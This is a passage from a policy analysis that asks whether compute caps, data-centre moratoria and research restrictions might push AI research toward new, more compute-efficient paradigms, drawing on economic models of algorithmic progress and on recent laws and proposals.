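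Estimates from other people in the discussion varied widely. One participant guessed that a halt would cut overall progress to about a quarter of its speed, as in the simulation, because about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. Another thought existing chips were already enough for overwhelmingly superhuman AI, and that ending all processor production would multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3. A third expected a halt to be more effective, on the view that researchers could find what language models lack only by building and studying ever larger ones. A fourth thought that copying the mammalian brain would be enough and would take no more compute than the world already has.

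One reader raised the redirection argument, worrying that if researchers lost the easy option of scaling, all the pressure would be to improve algorithms. Another replied that researchers currently choose whatever gives the most insight per month, even if it wastes compute. With less compute, they would get more insight from each chip but still progress more slowly, though the slowdown would be smaller than it first appears. This resembles AI Impacts' objection, and both are weaker for long-shot research that laboratories neglect for commercial reasons.

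### How easily researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace people, a laboratory should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that response gives an estimate of σ.

Using total research compute, they found a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can replace each other easily. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade,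 while leading models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive.

Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They warned that the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They described the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make compute a bottleneck even without the assumption about large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

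People also dispute the common practice of taking today's laboratory as the starting point for the CES form and calculating the most that extra labour could add. One critic imagined a world with the same amount of compute but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal one. That researcher could do the same calculation and conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues would add little. The result therefore depends on whether today's laboratories are already short of compute or of people, which choosing a value for σ does not determine.

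If researchers do need large experiments, a cap on single training runs might help them. In that version of the model, research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at the size of its largest model, and a cap stops that model from growing. Normally, most of any extra research compute would go into making each experiment bigger. Under a cap, if research compute kept tripling every year, a laboratory could run three times as many full-size experiments each year as the year before. This is probably the best support for the redirection argument in any of these models, although the experiments would probably improve existing language models first.

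A cap would also free compute intended for larger final training runs, but estimates of how much vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Even if a cap stopped these runs, the laboratory would have only about 11 percent more compute for experiments. With the AI Futures exponent of 0.4, its research effort would rise by about 4 percent. With the ratio of final-run to experiment compute that Whitfill and Wu used, the laboratory could have four times as much compute for experiments, and the same exponent would give 74 percent more research effort. The lower share for final runs seems more plausible, since researchers have found similar shares at Chinese companies and for the open Olmo 3 models.

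Freed compute alone would therefore probably make k only slightly greater than 1. It could have a larger effect on a neglected approach if laboratories gave most of it to that approach, but these models don't cover that possibility.

### AI systems that do research

If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers can still grow during a freeze on compute. A laboratory could use its existing chips to run thousands of AI researchers looking for better algorithms. Each improvement might let it run more of them, or better ones, on the same chips. Research could then shift toward algorithms even if no human researchers changed jobs.

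Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep speeding itself up without any more compute or human staff. The condition is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the percentage by which 1 percent more research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimated c at 6.5, which means it takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency to gain one point. They put r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort each seem to have tripled every year. Each new point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent to keep the acceleration going.

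Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

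The 15 percent threshold is very uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough. At the 1.5-fold rate that the paper lists for small-scale pretraining, the threshold is about 42 percent. The lower rate may better describe a world with frozen compute, because some of the most valuable methods helped more as training runs grew.

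Most of the other evidence comes from the laboratories' own measurements, which Cunningham and colleagues collected:

| Laboratory | Self-reported measurement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025 |
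| OpenAI | The share of research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress, and a share that starts near zero can grow 100-fold and still be small. OpenAI's figure does show that the company considers AI labour worth a rapidly growing part of its compute. If total compute were frozen, using chips to run AI researchers would leave fewer for experiments.

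Automated researchers need to run experiments too. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, AI labour can't cause runaway progress on fixed compute unless φ is above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, which they consider possible.

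METR tested AI agents on a real optimisation problem, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human enthusiasts had already worked on. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of the agents' progress against spending came from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer. Still, if AI agents doing research quickly use up the easy ideas, they would make a cap on compute less effective for a while without bringing a new paradigm much closer.

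Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, than with designing architectures. They show how this could produce a brief spurt of progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free would only double the efficiency of training. However, they allow that an AI with narrow skills might, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discover algorithms that learn from little data and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would be close to the kind of system Byrnes fears.

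How much a halt would encourage redirection therefore depends on when it begins. In the simulation, a halt in 2027 delays the automated coder until 2039, along with any help it would give to the search for a new paradigm. A halt just after automated coders arrived would leave laboratories with capable AI researchers, far more chips than in 2027, and only algorithms left to improve, so k would probably be much higher. But by then the current path might also be close to dangerous AI, so even a large k might not make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

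### Could researchers change direction in these models?

All the models above treat algorithmic progress as a single quantity, so they can't represent laboratories switching from one approach to another.

| Model | Inputs to research | Can researchers change direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Experiment compute (and people, in an appendix) | No |
| Whitfill and Wu | Experiment compute, people and AI labour | No |
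| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Experiment compute, coding labour and research taste | No, but the forecasters adjust for it by judgment |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Experiment compute, people and AI labour | Not in the main models, but an appendix discusses it |

Other recent models seem no better suited to the question. *GATE* (2025), which models AI's effects on the whole economy, again represents algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity that software research increases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human labour in research and leaves a full treatment of compute to future work.

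The delay from 2030 to 2039 is therefore a result about language models and their improvements. It may even be too short for them, if better algorithms depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if T stays fixed, capability can never exceed T². A halt in compute growth would therefore eventually stop progress.

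But they suggest that developers may have invented methods for large training runs because they expected to have more compute. If compute were limited for a long time, developers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, as in Acemoglu's theory of scarce and plentiful inputs. The paper lists this effect among the things to add to the model later.

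Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, uses his judgment to adjust for a similar omission. He notes that projects with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments, and that this "isn't modeled". For reasons including this and the automation of chip research and production, he raised his estimate from 43 to 60 percent for the chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years. However, he was considering a world without a halt in compute growth.

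To test redirection properly, a modeller would need to add a second line of research with its own compute and staffing needs, and a rule for how researchers choose between the two lines. The modeller would also have to know how far the second line is from dangerous AI, and no one can measure that for a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. A simpler option, which Kokotajlo mentions in passing, is to assume a fixed chance each year that a new paradigm arrives.

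Suppose the yearly chance of a dangerous new paradigm is 3 percent, and a halt at the start of 2027 raises it by half, to 4.5 percent. The chance that one arrives before the original date for the automated coder, a little over three years after the halt begins, rises from about 9 to 14 percent. But the halt also postpones the automated coder to 2039, and the chance that a new paradigm arrives before then is about 42 percent. It would be about 31 percent even if the halt had no effect on the yearly chance. Most of the increase from 9 to 42 percent therefore comes from the delay, which gives a new paradigm more time to appear before the automated coder.

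## What the evidence means for rules based on compute

Few of the laws that mention compute would stop anyone from using more of it. By late November 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that attach duties to large training runs. Members of the US Congress had proposed a halt to data centre construction, and researchers at MIRI had drafted a worldwide ban on training above a set size. The redirection argument applies mainly to these two proposals, because only they would take away compute that developers would otherwise use.

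| Rule | Effect on scaling | Status in late 2026 | Could it redirect research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Hardly |
| California's SB 53 | Duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Hardly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much like California's | Takes effect in January 2027 | Hardly |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new or upgraded AI data centres in the United States | Bills in committee | Yes, but it would also hold back experiments |
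| MIRI's draft agreement | No training above a set size, worldwide | A proposal only | Yes, unless its limits on research work |

### Duties above a threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but developers could not be fined for another year. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

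A compute threshold gives only developers near it a reason to use less compute, and some of them may not need to. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose one.

The European Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, using criteria such as their capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A company that replaced the transformer with an equally dangerous architecture that needed less compute could still face the same duties, if the Commission learned of the model. The Act does not limit training itself, but the Commission's power to restrict market access might discourage scaling if developers came to expect that their largest models would never reach the European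 market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York lawmakers amended their RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and neither state forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

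Better methods can still undermine these laws, even though the laws do almost nothing to encourage such methods. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4 but used less training compute than the EU's threshold, while outside estimates put GPT-4 at twice the threshold. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would examine GPT-4 but not V3.

### A halt to building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as other sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

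The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and a right for affected communities to reject data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Supporters openly aim to slow AI, among other aims such as lowering electricity bills. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, described the purpose as giving "democracy a chance to catch up".

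The bill looked unlikely to pass at first. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that it amounted to waving a "surrender flag" to China. In June, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced a companion bill with nine cosponsors in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The companion bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in August, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). That committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, already favoured a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

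The Democrats then won both chambers in November's elections. Two weeks later, several current and incoming members called for Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley had also called for a moratorium. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan said Hawley had identified a real problem with electricity costs but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response".

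The bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and the Trump administration wants more data centres.

The redirection argument depends heavily on the word "upgrading", which the bill does not define. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, American AI companies' domestic compute would almost stop growing. Otherwise, they could keep installing faster chips in their existing buildings, and the limit would be much looser.

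Either way, companies could move their existing chips from large training runs to experiments, but the total compute for experiments would stop growing, or grow more slowly. The AI Futures simulation of this kind of halt suggests that algorithmic progress would then gradually slow, so k could easily fall below 1. But having no end date would tend to raise k, because people invest more in alternatives when they expect a shortage to last, as in the cotton case.

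The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, making it harder for American companies to build abroad instead. China could continue with its own chips, so Fetterman's objection still holds, but it concerns AI development moving to other countries rather than research shifting to new architectures.

The bill also requires a federal approval system to be in place before construction resumes. AI products would need approval regardless of their architecture or how little compute went into them. This would cover a new paradigm much better than a FLOP threshold does, but only when someone tries to release a product, and Byrnes expects developers of the kind of AI he fears to skip early releases.

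### A worldwide cap

MIRI's draft agreement, written by Aaron Scher and colleagues in 2025, goes furthest. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin, and officials would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Barnett's 2026 paper describes how such a regime would work. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

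No government has adopted the plan. It would require leading laboratories in both China and the United States to stop scaling, which would give them a stronger incentive to redirect research than any other rule discussed here. Scher and his co-authors therefore included restrictions on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. They don't claim that the cap would be enough on its own, so a fair assessment of their plan has to consider the cap and the research restrictions together.

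### How a fixed number loses its force

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. A small group has eight H100 chips, half the number at which the draft agreement would start tracking a cluster. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, a thousandth of what the group needs.

The time until the requirement falls to what those chips can do in a year is

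T = ln(1,000) / (k × ln r)

where r is the factor by which better methods normally reduce the requirement each year. As before, k is how much faster or slower algorithmic progress becomes under the rule. If r is 3 and the rule has no effect on research, T is 6.9/1.1, or about 6.3 years. The group would then need another year to do the training.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Research at half speed (k = 0.5) | No change (k = 1) | Research half as fast again (k = 1.5) |
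|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 30.6 years | 15.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 3-fold | 12.6 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

At the 3-fold rate, redirection that raises k from 1 to 1.5 makes a cap last two years less. Uncertainty about r, the ordinary rate of progress, matters more, since even in the "no change" column the cap lasts anywhere from under two years to over fifteen. A government that chose a cap without knowing r would have only a vague idea of how long the cap would last, even if it were certain that researchers wouldn't change direction.

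Which row applies also depends on whether the ability already exists, because the fastest rates measure how quickly developers catch up with models others have already trained. If no model has the ability yet and the law bans training one large enough to reach it, the slower rows seem more realistic. The first column corresponds to the AI Futures forecaster's rough calculation for a halt in compute growth.

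Hardware also affects the dates. If the group keeps replacing its chips and gets 1.3 times as much compute for its money each year, the time needed falls from 6.3 years to 5.1. Starting with twice as many chips brings the date forward by less than eight months at the 3-fold rate.

Barnett distinguishes two problems that follow from this erosion. Developers in monitored data centres could eventually train dangerous models with runs below the cap, and governments would then have to lower it. Later, people could train such models on clusters too small to monitor. Tracking smaller clusters would help for a while, but Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

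The formula describes steady improvement in known methods. A new paradigm could cut the compute requirement a thousandfold at once, and the date would then depend almost entirely on when someone discovered that paradigm.

### Inference scaling

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, and developers soon commonly used inference scaling, which means letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem to get better results. Measures of training compute don't include this extra computation, which improved the score of OpenAI's o3 on Chollet's puzzles.

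OpenAI turned to longer reasoning because it worked, and no cap on training runs pushed it to do so. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were still almost a year from taking effect, and they would not have limited the size of the models it could train. If developers had made the same discovery a few months after a government capped training runs, many people would have concluded that the cap caused it.

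Compute thresholds remain partly effective. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is still training, so its compute counts under the European and Californian laws. A limit on chips restricts inference as well as training. Long reasoning also costs money with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. A small group might therefore afford dangerous abilities for a single valuable problem but not for everyday use.

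Inference would be much harder for a government to control than training. Barnett points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. He also suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters could supply it. This is reasonable for now, but more efficient models would weaken that protection, just as better training methods weaken a compute cap.

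### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often beat larger ones released a year or two earlier, because developers improve their data, their training and the techniques they apply after training. In her view, regulators who set compute thresholds overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale, and the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce risk.

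Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it more easily than almost any other property of a model. They recommended using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, then evaluations and other evidence to decide what the developer must do.

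This answers much of Hooker's criticism of the EU's law, which lets developers contest the presumption and lets officials designate models below the line. If the number is somewhat wrong, the main harms are some unnecessary paperwork and some models that nobody examines. The same argument is a much weaker defence of a cap, because under a cap the number determines what people may build, and a mistake could prohibit harmless models or permit dangerous ones. Inference scaling has also strengthened Hooker's case since she wrote.

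### Changing the number or the trigger

A threshold that falls over time could keep pace with better methods. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the AI Act's thresholds when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Yet a copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the compute threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations in September 2026.

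Whether the European Commission should raise or lower its compute threshold depends on the aim. The Commission has said it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". Developers keep using more compute for those models, which is a reason to raise it. If the aim is instead to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, the Commission should lower the threshold as methods improve. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the field, which fits the first aim. The second aim matters more to anyone worried about redirecting research, and the Commission could serve both by adding another threshold.

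A falling threshold covers more developers each year, including university groups and small companies that don't work on the most advanced models. It also requires a good estimate of the rate of progress. If a government lowered its threshold threefold a year while compute requirements fell sixfold, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years. If it overestimated the rate, it would burden people for no benefit.

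Triggers based on capability avoid this problem, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons still applies if a company invents an architecture that needs less compute. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after training. By then it may be too late, since Barnett argues that nobody can reliably prove to a suspicious rival state that all copies of a trained model are gone. He also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. A system that keeps learning while in use, as Byrnes expects, might pass the test and become dangerous afterwards.

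Regulators could also regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on large AI developers, perhaps identified by their spending on research and development. This would remove the slight incentive to keep a model under a FLOP threshold, and it would still cover a large developer that switched to a new paradigm.

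A rule based on revenue would probably miss SSI, which was well funded but still working towards its first product in August 2026. A rule based on research spending might cover it. Neither would cover a handful of people with a few chips. How serious that gap is depends mostly on whether Byrnes is right that such a small group could build something dangerous.

### Limits on experiments and research

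A government worried about redirection could try to slow the search for new methods directly. In his 2025 paper, Barnett described two ways of limiting the compute used for experiments. Officials could give each researcher or company a budget of operations, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, and enforce it by allocating time on central computers or by building counters into chips. Or they could limit the hardware each may own to, say, five H100s, and enforce this with a chip register and location checks. The second limit is looser, since five H100s running at 40 percent of top speed perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP a month.

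Unlike a cap on single training runs, these limits would reduce the compute that researchers need to explore new architectures. But limits this strict would also restrict academics, safety researchers and scientists who use AI in medicine or climate research. Researchers could still develop many new methods under them, as Barnett's catalogue suggests. Barnett thought compute caps would probably need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks.

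In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett is more definite. He writes that, because of the erosion described above, governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress "for more than a few months". How soon they would need them depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months, which a government could offset by lowering its cap a little. At sixtyfold a year, it falls by a factor of almost 8. "A few months" therefore looks too pessimistic if the lower estimates are right, but a restriction meant to last ten years would face the problem under any of the usual estimates.

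Barnett leaves the exact scope of the restrictions open. Ideally, he says, they would apply only to research that increases general AI capabilities, so people could still benefit from safer kinds of AI. Governments would also need to stop work on distributed training, which spreads one large run over many separate clusters and would make small clusters harder to ignore.

Barnett acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work, but researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate. A state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is also unlikely to show them a secret research programme, and a state with no such programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none. Barnett thinks it helps that fairly few people can advance the most capable models, because a government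 that recruited many of them for a secret project might find it hard to hide.

That advantage is much smaller for a new paradigm. Its inventor might be a neuroscientist or a graduate student whom inspectors have no reason to interview, and the early experiments might run on a gaming computer. Inspectors would also learn little from interviews about research done by AI systems. Barnett concedes that restrictions aimed at people would be far less effective once AI can automate AI research.

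Banning research on more efficient AI would restrict freedom of inquiry even if the ban were easy to enforce. Much AI research consists of mathematics and short computer programs, and a method that makes training cheaper can help a hospital as well as a weapons programme. Officials would have to judge which ideas scientists may pursue before anyone knows what the ideas will lead to. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That protection isn't absolute, and governments already keep some research secret, most obviously on the design of nuclear weapons, but that is a far narrower field than research on AI efficiency.

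Safety research could suffer too, because the same experiment may show how a model works and how to improve it. If researchers could no longer publish, outsiders would find it harder to spot mistakes, and the most determined people might continue in secret. However, Barnett points out that governments can sometimes recover smuggled chips but can't make people forget a published method. He classes both continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of a new paradigm as "almost impossible" to undo.

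His immediate recommendations are much milder than a ban on research. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor chips, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps don't limit scaling, so they give researchers no reason to change direction. They would make a cap easier to enforce if governments later chose one, but would do little against a system that needs only a few chips.

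### Monitoring new methods

Officials could monitor research without restricting it. Sanderson and colleagues argue that oversight should include ways to understand and anticipate algorithmic research, and potentially to guide it. A regulator might ask large developers to report any method that greatly reduces the compute needed for a given ability, or that makes existing safety tests unreliable. Barnett suggests tracking AI capabilities through measures such as whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and inspectors stationed permanently at laboratories, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. These measures could also help officials monitor research.

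Congress may consider something similar in 2027. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The rewritten bill would override only less strict state AI laws. Its original Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Reporting requirements address the "less warning" version of the redirection argument better than the claim that regulation would speed up dangerous AI. They would not delay a new paradigm, but they might give a government some months to respond if a large company found one. Developers would object to handing over their most valuable secrets, and a government database of the most efficient methods would be an obvious target for spies. Officials would also need enough expertise to recognise an important idea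 from small experiments, and even developers often fail to do this.

The companies most likely to report are those already working with regulators. A cap might shift some research to smaller groups, as Byrnes suggested, so a government that introduced one would need to watch a wider range of researchers than it does today, including people who have never trained a large model.
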